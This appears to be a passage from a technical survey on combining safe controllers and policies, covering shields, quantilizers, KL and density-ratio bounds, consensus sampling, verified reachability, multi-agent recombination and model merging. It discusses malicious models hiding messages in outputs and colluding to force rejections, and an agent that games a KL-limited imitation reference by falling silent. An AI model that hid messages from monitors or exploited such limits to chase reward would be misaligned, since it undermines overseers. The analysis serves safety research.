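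Step 3 also checks only the next move. This is enough on a grid, where the robot can stop or turn back before it enters a forbidden cell. The cart near the wall would pass the same check until it was too late to brake. A classical shield avoids this by removing such states in advance, but Safe-Comp does not do this.

The method also assumes that the map never changes and that every action has only one possible result. If the robot can slip, a path beside O may be clear when the method checks it and still lead into O on a later run. For random environments, Chen and colleagues suggest using expected costs or limits on risk, which they say would sacrifice exact optimality. The method could then guarantee, at best, a probability of avoiding violations, not that they never happen.

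Another limitation is that if the goal and the forbidden region are connected, the safe skill doesn't learn to avoid the forbidden region on the way to the goal. Chen and colleagues therefore advise designers to keep such regions apart. For the delivery robot, this would rule out a parcel drop on a landing that adjoins a forbidden stairwell.

The experiments are example paths in small, fixed environments, including a simple three-dimensional one. They show that the planner handles "or", "and" and "then" as intended. They don't test what happens when a move goes wrong or a safe skill fails, and the claim that rules are never violated holds only if neither happens.

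## Combining policies that each stay close to a reference policy

A shield requires a model of what each action can lead to, and a chain of skills requires known entry states. A designer who has neither may still have a *reference policy* with a long record of few accidents. Staying close to this reference limits a new policy's risk. The strength of that limit depends on how closeness is measured, and the limit still holds after some ways of combining policies but not others.

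### What closeness guarantees

If no trajectory has a density ratio above C, an event with probability ε under the reference has probability at most Cε under the new policy. This holds for every event, including accidents the designer has not thought of.

A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor introduced in *Quantilizers* (2016), uses this bound directly. It ranks the reference policy's possible actions by a measured reward and keeps the top fraction q of the reference's probability. It then picks one of the kept actions at random, in the same proportions as the reference. If q is 0.1, each kept action becomes ten times as probable, and the rest get probability zero. If one in 10,000 of the reference's actions leads to a fall, at most one in 1,000 of the quantilizer's actions does.

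Keeping a policy close to a reference policy is meant to limit harms that the reward doesn't account for. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent that maximizes its stock-market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash.

*When to use quantilization* explains why no policy can improve on Taylor's bound. If a policy makes some action t times as probable as the reference does, that action might cause all the hidden harm, in which case the policy's expected harm is t times the reference's. Among policies that keep t within a given limit, the quantilizer gets the highest measured reward. These results assume that the reward leaves out only harms. If it also leaves out large benefits, a quantilizer may stop producing them, and only exact imitation of the reference keeps a guarantee.

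A limit on the KL divergence is much weaker, because the KL divergence is an average. To see what it guarantees, sort all trajectories into those that contain the bad event and those that don't. Sorting can only lower the KL divergence, so if p is the new policy's risk,

$$\mathrm{KL} \;\ge\; p\ln\frac{p}{\varepsilon} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\varepsilon} \;\ge\; p\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} - \ln 2$$

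The second step uses the fact that p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is never below −ln 2. Rearranging gives

$$p \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL} + \ln 2}{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$$

The reference policy's risk now appears only inside a logarithm. The table compares a density ratio of at most 2 with a KL divergence of at most ln 2 (about 0.69). Every policy that meets the first limit also meets the second.

| Risk under the reference | Bound from the density ratio | Bound from the KL divergence | Highest risk that the KL limit really allows |
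|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2% | 30% | 28% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.02% | 15% | 11% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0002% | 10% | 7% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.0000000002% | 5% | 3% |

The last column shows that almost all of the bound's weakness comes from the KL limit itself rather than the derivation. Reducing the reference policy's probability of failure from one in a million to one in a trillion only halves the bound.

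If the reference never causes the bad event, a policy with a finite density ratio or KL divergence from it never does either, so both measures preserve hard safety properties. Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event, lacks this property. A policy within a distance of 0.01 can cause the event in 1% of runs even if the reference never does. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that when an agent maximizes reward under a limit on total variation distance, the only actions that become more probable are those with the highest expected reward. If the reward is faulty, these may be the actions that the designer wanted to prevent.

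### Mixing and switching

Mixing policies preserves both bounds if the robot picks one policy at random at the start of a run and follows it to the end. The density ratio of a mixture is the weighted average of the parts' ratios, so it can't exceed C. The KL divergence of a mixture is at most the weighted average of the parts' divergences.

Choosing between two policies by coin toss at every step can break a limit on trajectory probabilities that each policy satisfies. Suppose a run has two steps, and no trajectory may be more than five times as probable as under the reference policy. The first policy makes a certain action five times as probable at the first step and copies the reference at the second. The second policy copies the reference at the first step and makes a certain action five times as probable at the second. Under either policy, the trajectory with both actions is five times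 as probable as under the reference. With a coin toss at each step, each action is three times as probable, so the trajectory is nine times as probable.

Combining policies is more likely to preserve a limit that applies to each action in each state. If no part ever makes an action more than α times as probable as the reference does, then neither does a controller that mixes the parts step by step or switches between them by any rule.

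If each policy at most doubles the reference policy's probability of any action, so does a controller that switches between them. In the lift example, suppose the robot is equally likely to arrive at either floor, and on each floor the reference takes the stairs, where the robot always falls, with probability 0.1. Policy A doubles this probability on the first floor and policy B doubles it on the second, so each policy falls in 15% of runs. A controller that follows A on the first floor and B on the second falls in 20% of runs. This exceeds a 15% threshold that both policies met, but it stays within the limit of twice the reference's 10%.

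### Multiplying policies

Designers often want a policy that satisfies two rewards together. In entropy-regularized control with a temperature of 1, the best policy for a single choice is proportional to the reference probability times e raised to the reward. For the sum of two rewards, the best policy is therefore proportional to the product of the two separate policies divided by the reference:

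$$\pi(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{\pi_1(a)\,\pi_2(a)}{\rho(a)}, \qquad Z = \sum_a \frac{\pi_1(a)\,\pi_2(a)}{\rho(a)}$$

Suppose there are three actions and the third is harmful.

| Policy | First action | Second action | Harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 |
| Policy 1 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Policy 2 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Equal mixture | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Best policy for the average of the rewards | 0.454 | 0.454 | 0.092 |
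| Best policy for the sum of the rewards | 0.247 | 0.247 | 0.505 |

Neither component policy makes any action more than twice as probable as the reference policy does, and each has a KL divergence of only 0.63 from the reference. Yet the policy for the summed rewards chooses the harmful action about 51% of the time. This result involves no approximation error, unlike averaging value functions for a task with several steps.

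The rewards explain the result. Up to a constant, policy 1's reward is 0.67 for the first action, −3.90 for the second and 0.69 for the harmful one. Policy 2's reward is the same with the first two actions swapped. Each reward is very low for the harmless action that the other policy usually takes. Both are slightly higher for the harmful action than for either harmless one, and that action was rare only because the reference policy gave it a low probability. Adding the two rewards gives −3.23 for each harmless action and 1.39 for the harmful one.

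The quantity Z measures how much the two policies overlap. Dividing the combined policy by the reference gives the product of the two density ratios divided by Z. If each ratio is at most C, then

$$P(\text{harm}) \;\le\; \frac{C^2\,\varepsilon}{Z}$$

Z is 1 if one of the policies is the reference itself, and it falls towards 0 as the policies favour different actions. In the example, C² is 4 and Z is 0.079, so the bound on the risk is 50.5%, and the combined policy's risk equals this bound. If Z were at least 1, the risk could not exceed 4%.

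The less the plans kept by two quantilizers overlap, the more their combination can raise the probability of a bad plan. Suppose one quantilizer keeps the fastest 10% of the reference policy's plans and another keeps the 10% that use the least battery. The product formula then gives the reference policy restricted to plans that both keep. If speed and battery use are unrelated, these are 1% of all plans, and each becomes 100 times as probable. If the two goals usually conflict, perhaps only 0.1% of plans remain, and each becomes 1,000 times as probable. A fall that happens in 1 in 10,000 of the reference policy's plans could then happen in 1 in 10 of the combination's.

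Multiplying the two policies without dividing by the reference gives the harmful action a probability of only 0.0202 in the example, but this version also fails when the policies overlap less. If policy 1 gave the second action probability zero, policy 2 gave the first action probability zero, and both still gave the harmful action 0.02, every version of the product would choose the harmful action every time. Unlike a mixture, a product keeps any ban that a single part imposes, but it can exceed a risk limit that a mixture would keep because all the parts share it.

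If a product of policies exceeds the ratio limit, a designer can apply the limit again after combining them. Among policies that at most double the reference's probabilities, the closest to the summed-reward policy is (0.49, 0.49, 0.02), which has the same risk as either part. This works however the parts were combined, as does placing a single shield after an averaging step.

### Consensus sampling

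Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine policies in a way that needs no reference but sometimes gives no answer. They consider generative models, such as language models, some of which may be malicious. The method only has to sample from each model and calculate the probability of any output, so it applies equally to controllers that choose actions at random. It assumes that at least s of the k parts are safe, without knowing which ones, and works as follows:

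1. Pick one of the k parts at random and sample an output from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each part gives to this output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
4. After a rejection, start again. If R rounds end without an accepted output, abstain.

In any one round, the probability of releasing a given output is exactly the average of the s smallest probabilities that the parts give it. This is never more than the average over the s safest parts. Adding up R rounds gives

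$$P(\text{harm}) \;\le\; R \times (\text{average risk of the } s \text{ safest parts})$$

The bound holds for every definition of harm, regardless of what the other parts do. A plain mixture lacks this protection. If one of three models always produces harmful outputs, an equal mixture produces them at least a third of the time.

The drawback of this method is that it abstains, and in the three-action example all of its safety comes from abstaining. If we assume that one of the two policies is trustworthy and allow one round, the method releases each action with the smaller of its two probabilities, which are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02, and abstains with probability 0.96. The risk is 0.02, which satisfies the bound, but half of the actions it releases are harmful. With ten rounds, it abstains 66% of the time and causes harm 17% of the time, and with unlimited rounds the risk approaches 50%.

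More overlap between the safe parts improves the balance between risk and abstention. If Z is now the probability that a single round releases anything, the method abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R. Kalai and colleagues show that when a majority of the parts is safe, Z is at least Δ/s, where s is the number of safe parts and Δ is their overlap, the sum over all outputs of the smallest probability that any safe part gives to each output. With three parts, two of them safe, and an overlap of 0.2, the method abstains with probability at most 0.9^R. Guaranteeing an abstention rate below 5% takes 29 rounds, which also raises the limit on risk to 29 times that of the safe parts. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method offers a better trade-off between worst-case risk and abstention.

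For a controller, abstaining must be safe. A delivery robot can usually stop, but the aircraft with a minimum speed can't. Kalai and colleagues also warn that their bound covers one output at a time and that risk can accumulate over repeated use. With s = 1 and R = 1, however, the method never gives an action a higher probability than any part gives it, so a run with many steps is no riskier than it would be under the safest part. But the robot may abstain at any step, so it will seldom finish a long task unless the parts agree closely.

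The idea comes from Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), who wanted to stop generative models from reproducing copyrighted works. Their method, which corresponds to the case s = 1, trains models on separate portions of the data and samples only where the models agree. Their experiments also showed that even harmless language models can overlap very little. Kalai and colleagues note that the overlap may shrink exponentially as the output gets longer, and expect the method to work better for short, tightly specified answers such as yes-or-no decisions.

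Experiments on consensus sampling used hidden messages, which nobody can detect by inspecting the output alone. In one experiment, three sources produced 64-bit strings, and one of them hid a secret of up to 16 bits. Consensus sampling suppressed longer secrets more strongly because the safe sources were less likely to produce them by chance. In another, two ordinary copies of an image generator and one malicious source each generated images for 30 prompts, and the malicious source hid a 20-digit number in its images.

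| Method | Abstained | Released an image with the hidden number |
|---|---|---|
| Equal mixture | 0% | 33% (by construction) |
| Consensus sampling, 1 round | 37% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, 2 rounds | 23% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, 3 rounds | 10% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, 4 rounds | 0% | 0% |

This was an easy test. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. The malicious source gave probability 1 to its own image, which made the image easy to reject. With 30 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for each observed rate of zero extends to 12%. Kalai and colleagues describe the experiment as a sanity check.

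*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that consensus sampling abstains too often, and that colluding models can make it reject safe answers by giving them low probabilities. Such an attack can cost answers, but it can't push the risk above the bound. The paper's alternative never abstains. If all R rounds fail, it releases one of the rejected outputs, which adds a term to the bound:

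$$P(\text{harm}) \;\le\; R\,\mu + (1-Z)^R\,\rho_U$$

Here μ is the average risk of the safe models and ρ_U is the probability that the fallback output is harmful. The paper treats the new term as negligible, but this is true only if the number of rounds, R, is large compared with 1/Z, and the paper's safety bound requires R to be no larger than the number of models. With five models, five rounds and a Z of 0.2, the fallback decides the output 33% of the time. With a single round, the method releases its only candidate whether or not it passes the test, so it is equivalent to the equal mixture. The paper's experiments show better robustness than consensus sampling, but its proof does not show that abstention can be removed without making the output less safe.

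### Longer runs

The surroundings respond to an action the same way whichever policy chose it, so only the action probabilities matter when comparing two policies' trajectories. The KL divergence between the trajectories is the expected sum of the divergences at each step, over the states the robot visits under the new policy. Density ratios multiply across steps, so if the ratio at each step is at most α, the ratio after T steps is at most α^T.

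Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, turn the second fact into a method for adapting a safe controller to a new task. They start with a base policy whose risk ε they have bounded with a sampling test. The new policy's risk is then at most

$$\varepsilon\,\alpha^T$$

The designer doesn't need a model of the surroundings, as long as the surroundings behave as they did in the test. But the factor grows quickly with the number of steps. With α = 1.05, it is about 131 after 100 steps. To keep it below 10, α can be 1.11 for a run of 21 steps, 1.023 for 100 steps and only 1.0023 for 1,000 steps.

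A KL limit can be more informative than a ratio limit over long runs if the policy departs only slightly from the reference. Suppose the reference picks each of two actions with probability 0.5, and the new policy picks them with probabilities 0.525 and 0.475. The maximum ratio is 1.05, which gives a useless bound after 1,000 steps. The KL divergence is 0.00125 per step, or 1.25 in total. An accident with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference therefore has a probability of at most 14% under the new policy.

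The same growth occurs with a quantilizer. If it keeps the better half of the actions at each of ten steps, a trajectory can become 1,024 times as probable as under the reference policy, compared with twice as probable if it ranks complete plans once and keeps the better half. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

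Cloete and colleagues enforce their limit by replacing the task policy in each state with the closest policy whose ratio to the base policy never exceeds α. Their policies draw actions from normal distributions, so the ratio stays finite only if the new policy varies less than the base policy. The base policy therefore has to be fairly random for the new one to differ much from it.

They tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal within a time limit without entering a hazard. They calculated from about 10,000 runs that the base policy failed with probability at most 0.009. To keep T small, they let the robot choose a new action only a tenth as often as before and cut the maximum length of a run from 100 steps to 21. They then compared a task policy that had learned to drive straight to the goal without regard for the hazard with one that had trained with the ratio limit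 in place and so had learned to work within it.

| Ratio limit α | Guaranteed limit on the failure probability | Average steps, trained without the limit | Average steps, trained with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base policy) | 0.009 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| 1.12 | 0.1 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| 100 | none | 11.3 | 12.0 |

At α = 1.12, the robot saved 2% of its time while the guaranteed limit on failures rose elevenfold. The guarantee became useless at about α = 1.25. But Cloete and colleagues also ran 1,000 tests at each setting, and the upper bound on failures they calculated from these was about 0.025 over this whole range. For the policy that trained with the limit, this bound was still 0.025 at α = 100. The other policy failed much more often at that setting, and its average path crossed the hazard.

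The guaranteed bound is so loose because it allows for the case where every dangerous trajectory becomes α times as probable at every step. Probabilities must add up to 1, so a policy can raise some only by lowering others, and raising the dangerous ones does little to help a policy reach the goal. But the proof also covers tasks whose reward favours the dangerous trajectories, so the low failure rates at large α are evidence only about this task.

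### When the reference is itself learned

Often nobody can write down the trusted policy's probabilities. If the trusted policy is a group of careful people, for example, a designer has to train a model to imitate them and use that model as the reference. Cohen and colleagues show that a policy can stay close to the imitation and still be very far from how the people would act.

A policy can be close in KL divergence to a second policy, and the second close to a third, while the first is far from the third. Suppose a policy is trained to imitate people who never take a certain dangerous action, but it takes that action once in 1,000 times. The KL divergence of the people from the imitation is 0.001, which is about as good as training can achieve. A new policy that copies the imitation exactly has a KL divergence of 0 from it but an infinite divergence from the people. A policy that takes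 the dangerous action every time has a divergence of only ln 1,000, or 6.9, from the imitation.

Bounding the density ratio limits the damage better here. If people never cause the harm, a policy trained to imitate them causes it with probability at most about 0.001, its training error. A new policy whose density ratio to the imitation is at most 10 then causes harm at most about 1% of the time. This holds only if the training error is just as small in the situations where the new policy operates.

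Cohen and colleagues argue that in unfamiliar situations it won't be. Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of the people's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any program that predicts the people's actions, and any event that has never happened, such as the start of a year that lies in the future.
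2. Write a second program that makes the same predictions until the event and then predicts whatever earns a very high reward.
3. Both programs fit all past data equally well, so no amount of past data can favour the first over the second. The second is longer only by the Δ bits that it takes to describe the event, the reward and the search for a good policy.
4. The imitator therefore gives at least a share of about 2^−Δ to the high-reward behaviour. An agent can adopt this behaviour after the event at a total KL cost of about Δ bits, however long it then continues.

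More training data helps only by using up simple events, so that the next new one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. But the theorem doesn't give a value of Δ for a real system. The search program alone might take hundreds of bits, in which case the theorem would imply nothing about an agent with a KL limit of 10 or 20.

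Their experiment tests whether such a limit is enough in practice. The language model Mixtral served as the imitation of human writing. An agent that started from Mixtral played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. The agent received more reward when an automatic sentiment rating scored the student's replies as more positive. Its total KL divergence from Mixtral over a conversation of 256 tokens (pieces of words) could not exceed 10 in some runs and 20 in others.

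The agents, acting as the teacher, learned to send empty messages, which tended to produce empty replies. An empty reply was rated neutral and earned half of the maximum reward. With a limit of 20, the agent used much of its allowance early in the conversation to become silent, and staying silent then used almost none. With a limit of 10, it did the same with moderate success. GPT-3.5, as the judge, preferred the original model's teacher to the agent in 89% of comparisons at the limit of 20 and in 85% at the limit of 10.

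A KL divergence of 10 from the imitation model lets an agent always do something that the model does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence. They conclude that the agent was probably further from human behaviour than from the imitation model, though they could not measure this. When they lengthened the conversation without raising the limit on total divergence, empty messages were at least as frequent, although the average divergence per token had fallen. They therefore advise developers to watch total divergence rather than divergence per token.

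The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that an agent can steer an imitation into a simple, unhuman habit for a small one-time penalty. It doesn't show that the highest-reward habits are generally simple, as the theorem assumes. The habit in the experiment, silence, is also a mild failure compared with those that concern Cohen and colleagues.

One proposal is to use a more cautious imitation of people as the reference policy. It gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible explanation of the people's behavior gives it, and with the remaining probability it asks a person for help. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, the imitation never gives an action a higher probability than the people do, and it gives probability zero to actions they never take. A policy's KL divergence from the people is then at most its KL divergence from the imitation,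 so limiting its divergence from the imitation also limits its divergence from the people.

This is the same rule as consensus sampling with one trusted part and one round, except that the imitator asks for help instead of abstaining. It has the same weakness, which is that it is unlikely to act when plausible explanations disagree. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that requests for help become rare over time, because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite. But nobody can compute this imitator exactly, and Cohen and colleagues have not tested an approximation. They suggest that a collection of separately trained models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the collection might leave out the true explanation.

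## Guarantees that rest on learned functions and sampled tests

Most results on combining controllers assume that the parts are exact. In practice, a part is often a neural network that approximates a value function or a safe set, and its certificate often comes from test runs. Combining such parts can enlarge their errors and can take the robot to states where nobody has measured those errors.

### How errors pass through a combination

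If every learned value is within ε of the true one, taking a maximum or minimum keeps the error within ε, as in the Boolean task algebra. The error of a weighted sum can reach the sum of the parts' errors, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. Averaging two values therefore keeps the error within ε, but adding them can produce an error as large as 2ε.

Adamczyk and colleagues extend their two-sided bounds to values with a known error ε, provided the combining function is *L-Lipschitz*, meaning its output changes by at most L times as much as its input. They state that L is 1 for every function they list, but the list includes weighted sums. If all the inputs are off by ε in the same direction, a weighted sum is off by ε times the total of the weights.

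A small error in value can cause a large change in risk when two actions are nearly tied. At the delivery robot's first junction, the task part values the short route at 8.5 and the long one at 7. Suppose the avoidance part gives a fall a penalty of 32, and the robot falls on the short route with probability 0.05. The avoidance part then values the short route at −1.6 and the long one at 0. The sums are 6.9 and 7, so the robot should take the long route. If each part's values may be wrong by 0.1, each sum may be wrong by 0.2, and the robot may choose the short route instead. It loses only 0.1 in value, but its probability of falling rises from 0 to 5%. To rule this out, the true sums have to differ by more than 0.4. A penalty of 40 would be enough if the errors stayed the same size.

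Such mistakes add up over a longer run. If the combined values are within ε of the optimal values, each choice loses at most 2ε, so the whole run loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that limit is 20.

Taking a maximum also turns random errors into a consistent bias. Suppose ten parts should all give a state the value 0, and each is independently wrong by +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. The maximum is then +0.1 in 99.9% of cases, so the error is no larger than before, but it almost always makes the state look better than it is.

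### From an error bound to a margin

A designer can turn a known bound on a learned function's error into a margin for the safe set. In Hamilton-Jacobi methods, the avoid value is positive exactly where the robot can stay out of the hazard. If the learned value is within ε of the true one, every state with a learned value above ε is safe.

Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, derive such a bound for neural networks. Their avoid value V* is the smallest distance from the hazard that the robot can guarantee until a final time T, whatever disturbance occurs within given limits. The exact function equals the current distance at time T and satisfies a differential equation before then. If the network's value V misses the final distance by at most ε₁ and violates the equation by at most ε₂ everywhere, then

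$$|V(t,s) - V^*(t,s)| \;\le\; \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2\,(T-t)$$

The error grows with the remaining time because the learned value may fall by ε₂ every second, even under the action that the network rates best. With ε₁ = 0.02 metres and ε₂ = 0.05 metres per second, the margin is 0.12 metres for a two-second horizon and 3.02 metres for a one-minute horizon, which would exclude most of a corridor.

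A margin covers learning errors but not errors that the combination introduces. For the aircraft at x = 0 and v = 1, two perfectly trained networks, one for the wall and one for the minimum speed, would both output 0.5. The state would pass any margin below 0.5, even though the two rules conflict there.

### Why a low training error does not supply the bound

Training usually minimizes an average error over sampled states. An average error of 0.001 can mean an error of 1 in one state out of a thousand, and that state may be the one beside the stairs. Solanki and colleagues therefore train their network to reduce the largest error in each batch of samples as well as the average.

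*Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Hofgard, 2024) proves that if the largest violation of the equation and the final condition goes to zero, the learned values converge to the true ones throughout any bounded region. Hofgard notes that earlier work on related equations suggests that minimizing an average loss may not ensure this convergence. In his experiment, one aircraft tries to collide with another. A network trained on an average loss for about 16 hours was least accurate when the aircraft faced each other. About five minutes of further training on the largest sampled error noticeably reduced its maximum error.

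This theorem describes what happens as the loss approaches zero, so it does not give a margin for a finished network. It also assumes that the true value function is smooth, but avoid values often have kinks. Training estimates the largest error from 65,000 sampled points at each step, so it can miss a larger error between them.

### Verifying a neural network

To get a bound that holds between the samples, Solanki and colleagues use an *SMT solver*, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of mathematical conditions. They use it to search for any state and time at which the network's error exceeds ε₁ or ε₂. If it finds such a counterexample, they train the network further on nearby points and run the solver again. If the solver proves that none exists, the bound holds over the whole region. No algorithm can settle every query of this kind, so the procedure may not finish for a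 given network. Their main case study is a vehicle with two state variables, position and velocity.

Some methods expand the learned unsafe region until random tests near its edge show that it covers the true unsafe region with high probability. This takes less computation, but the guarantee is again statistical.

It also matters whether the verification covers a value function or a particular policy. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024) describes exact verification of the full equation as almost impossible for a neural network, and instead verifies a region that is safe under one given policy. A combined controller can use that policy as a fallback, but the region does not certify anything else the controller does. Solanki and colleagues' bound concerns the best available action, so it can support a shield that works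 with any task policy.

Both approaches verify a mathematical model of the closed loop, which is the controller and the machine it controls. Solanki and colleagues' model includes the equations of motion and the limits on actions and disturbances. The proof follows the robot's path, so it covers only paths that stay inside the verified region. A real robot may also have slow motors or a faulty position estimate that the model leaves out.

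### The combination visits other states

Even an accurate measurement of average error can stop applying when the parts are combined. Suppose an avoidance network's error is 0.01 in most of the building but 2 beside the stairs. Its own policy spends only 0.1% of its steps beside the stairs, so the average error along its runs is about 0.012. A combined controller that follows the task part's short route might spend 10% of its steps there, which would raise the average error to about 0.21 with the same network.

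An avoidance policy is especially prone to this problem because the better it works, the less experience it collects near the hazard. Mistakes by the combined controller make the shift worse. Suppose the controller makes a mistake in 0.1% of familiar states, and each mistake takes it to unfamiliar states where its actions are unreliable for the rest of the run. In a run of 100 steps, it averages about 5 unreliable steps, compared with 0.1 if it could recover at once.

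A designer can collect data from the combined controller's runs and retrain the parts on them. But retraining changes the parts, so their old certificates no longer apply. The new parts may also take the robot to different states, so the designer has to repeat the process until the visited states stop changing.

### What 1,000 clean runs establish

Sampled tests depend on the visited states in the same way. Cloete and colleagues certify their base policy with the *scenario approach*, which treats each test run as an independent random draw. If a policy fails with probability ε or more, the probability that it completes N runs without a failure is at most

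$$\beta = (1-\varepsilon)^N$$

For N = 1,000 and ε = 0.003, β is about 0.05. A policy that completes 1,000 clean runs therefore has a failure probability below 0.3%, with about 95% confidence. If k of the runs fail, the corresponding formula is

$$\beta = \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\,\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}$$

With the same confidence, one failure in 1,000 runs raises the limit to about 0.47%, and five failures raise it to about 1.05%. A limit of one in a million requires about three million runs without a failure, and no number of runs can establish a hard safety property.

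The result holds for the tested policy, start states, dynamics and run length. If each test started in one of ten equally likely rooms and the robot later always starts in just one of them, the limit rises from 0.3% to 3%. A change of policy can have a much larger effect, so Cloete and colleagues can transfer their certificate only to a policy close to the tested one. As the two corridors showed, a controller that switches between two tested policies mid-run needs its own test.

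### When each agent recombines its own policies

In a team, each agent's environment includes the other agents, so its learned values can become wrong when their policies change. *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (Zhao and Li, 2026) studies teams in which each agent applies generalized policy improvement to its own library of policies. For a single agent with accurate values, this method never does worse than the best policy in the library.

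The counterexample has two agents and two steps. At each step, each agent chooses A or B and receives a reward that depends on its own action. The rewards at the second step also depend on whether the agents chose the same action at the first step.

| | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, first step | 33 | 48 |
| Agent 2, first step | 56 | 94 |
| Agent 1, second step after equal choices | 36 | 60 |
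| Agent 2, second step after equal choices | 119 | 84 |
| Agent 1, second step after different choices | 101 | 27 |
| Agent 2, second step after different choices | 59 | 34 |

Under the best stored policy, agent 1 first chooses A while agent 2 chooses B, then both choose A, and the team earns 287. Agent 2 calculates that it can raise its own total from 153 to 175 by starting with A, and agent 1 calculates that A remains its best choice. Both therefore start with A, and the team earns 268. Agent 1 gets 93 instead of the 134 it expected.

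In this example, the loss arises because agent 2's value leaves out the effect of its choice on agent 1. Zhao and Li attribute the loss to agent 1's outdated estimate, but if agent 1 had known what agent 2 would do, it would have chosen B, and the team would have earned 264. A central planner that considers both agents' actions and rewards together earns 321.

Recombination can be worse than *every* policy in the library, as stated in the abstract, but the published example shows only that it can be worse than the best one. The agents earn 268, and the library's two policies are worth 287 and 213. Removing the weaker policy gives an example that does support the claim. Neither agent's choice depends on that policy, so the agents still earn 268, which is less than the 287 of the only policy left.

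Recombination keeps its guarantee if no agent affects another's movements or rewards, since each agent then has a separate problem. If agents do affect each other, Zhao and Li recommend that the whole team switch to one stored joint policy at a time. They tested both methods on a small grid where two agents competed for the same area. If both agents aimed for the same cell, they collided with a set probability.

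| Collision probability | Return, whole team switches together | Return, each agent recombines alone | Collision rate when each recombines alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.5 | 38.8 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 31.4 | 30.0 | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 31.3 | 21.0 | 22.5% |
| 1 | 31.2 | 7.1 | 36.9% |

With five agents and certain collisions, the return from separate recombination fell to −37, compared with 47 for joint switching. However, the learned values left out the penalty for collisions, so the experiment combines the effects of changed teammates and an incomplete reward.

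The missing penalty can also make joint switching fail. After Zhao and Li added a stored policy that sent both agents to the contested area, the team chose that policy because its estimated value was too high. The return fell to 7.1, although another stored policy earned 31.2. Joint switching is therefore safe only if the stored values are accurate, and "safe" in this paper means only that the return does not fall, so hazards may still occur.

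Zhao and Li also trained a network to choose a stored policy for each agent. The network's score was above joint switching's or within about 0.5 of it at every collision probability. They say the network does at least as well as both simpler methods everywhere, but it scored slightly below joint switching in several of these tests, and they give no proof.

### Merging the networks themselves

Developers of language models often combine separately trained networks by *merging*, which means averaging or otherwise combining their parameters. The merged network's output need not lie between the outputs of its parts. For example, a simple braking controller might multiply the nearness of an obstacle by one parameter and then by another. It brakes correctly with parameters (1, 1) and behaves identically with (−1, −1), but with their average, (0, 0), it never brakes. Models trained from a common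 starting point usually have parameters much closer together than these, but averaging alone doesn't guarantee that the merged model keeps a property its parts share.

In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged two versions of a small language model (one billion parameters). They had trained one version to grade how harmful medical requests are on a four-level scale, and the other to refuse harmful requests even when they are worded to seem harmless.

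| Model | Harm level correct | Disguised harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to grade | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Merged by plain averaging | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| Merged by three other methods | 0.6–12.9% | 81.2–85.3% | 72.9–80.5% |

The merged models mostly kept the ability to refuse but almost entirely lost the ability to grade. Random guessing among four levels would be right about 25% of the time, so the merged models probably often failed to give a grade. Training for refusal used about 29 times as many examples as training for grading and changed the parameters four to five times as much in each layer, so its changes dominated the merge. The two versions had not changed the original model in opposite directions.

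Choudhary and colleagues repeated the experiment with equal amounts of training data. The new refusal model refused 77% of disguised harmful requests, but its merged versions refused 29% to 69%, and none graded more than 20% of requests correctly. Balancing the data therefore did not preserve both abilities. The study covers one small model, one pair of abilities and equal merging weights, so other merges may do better.

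*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged instruction-tuned models with their base models and argues that any such merge is inherently at least as safe as the base model. As the base model's share grew, scores on a test of toxic language got worse, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed. These results are consistent with the claim for two models, but the braking example shows that averaging alone cannot guarantee it.

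More selective methods have had better results. *SafeMERGE* (2025) merges only some layers of a model that has lost some of its safety training through later training. For one model trained on school mathematics, it reports 78.5% accuracy, higher than the unmerged model's, and less harmful output than the original model's. *AlignMerge* (2025) keeps the merge close to a safety-trained part. It reports that models produced by plain merging sometimes gave technical hints in response to harmful requests and did worse on ordinary tasks. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that merged models often score better than either part on overall measures of human preference. It also warns that merging may create new vulnerabilities and recommends testing the merged model itself.

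### Testing the combination directly

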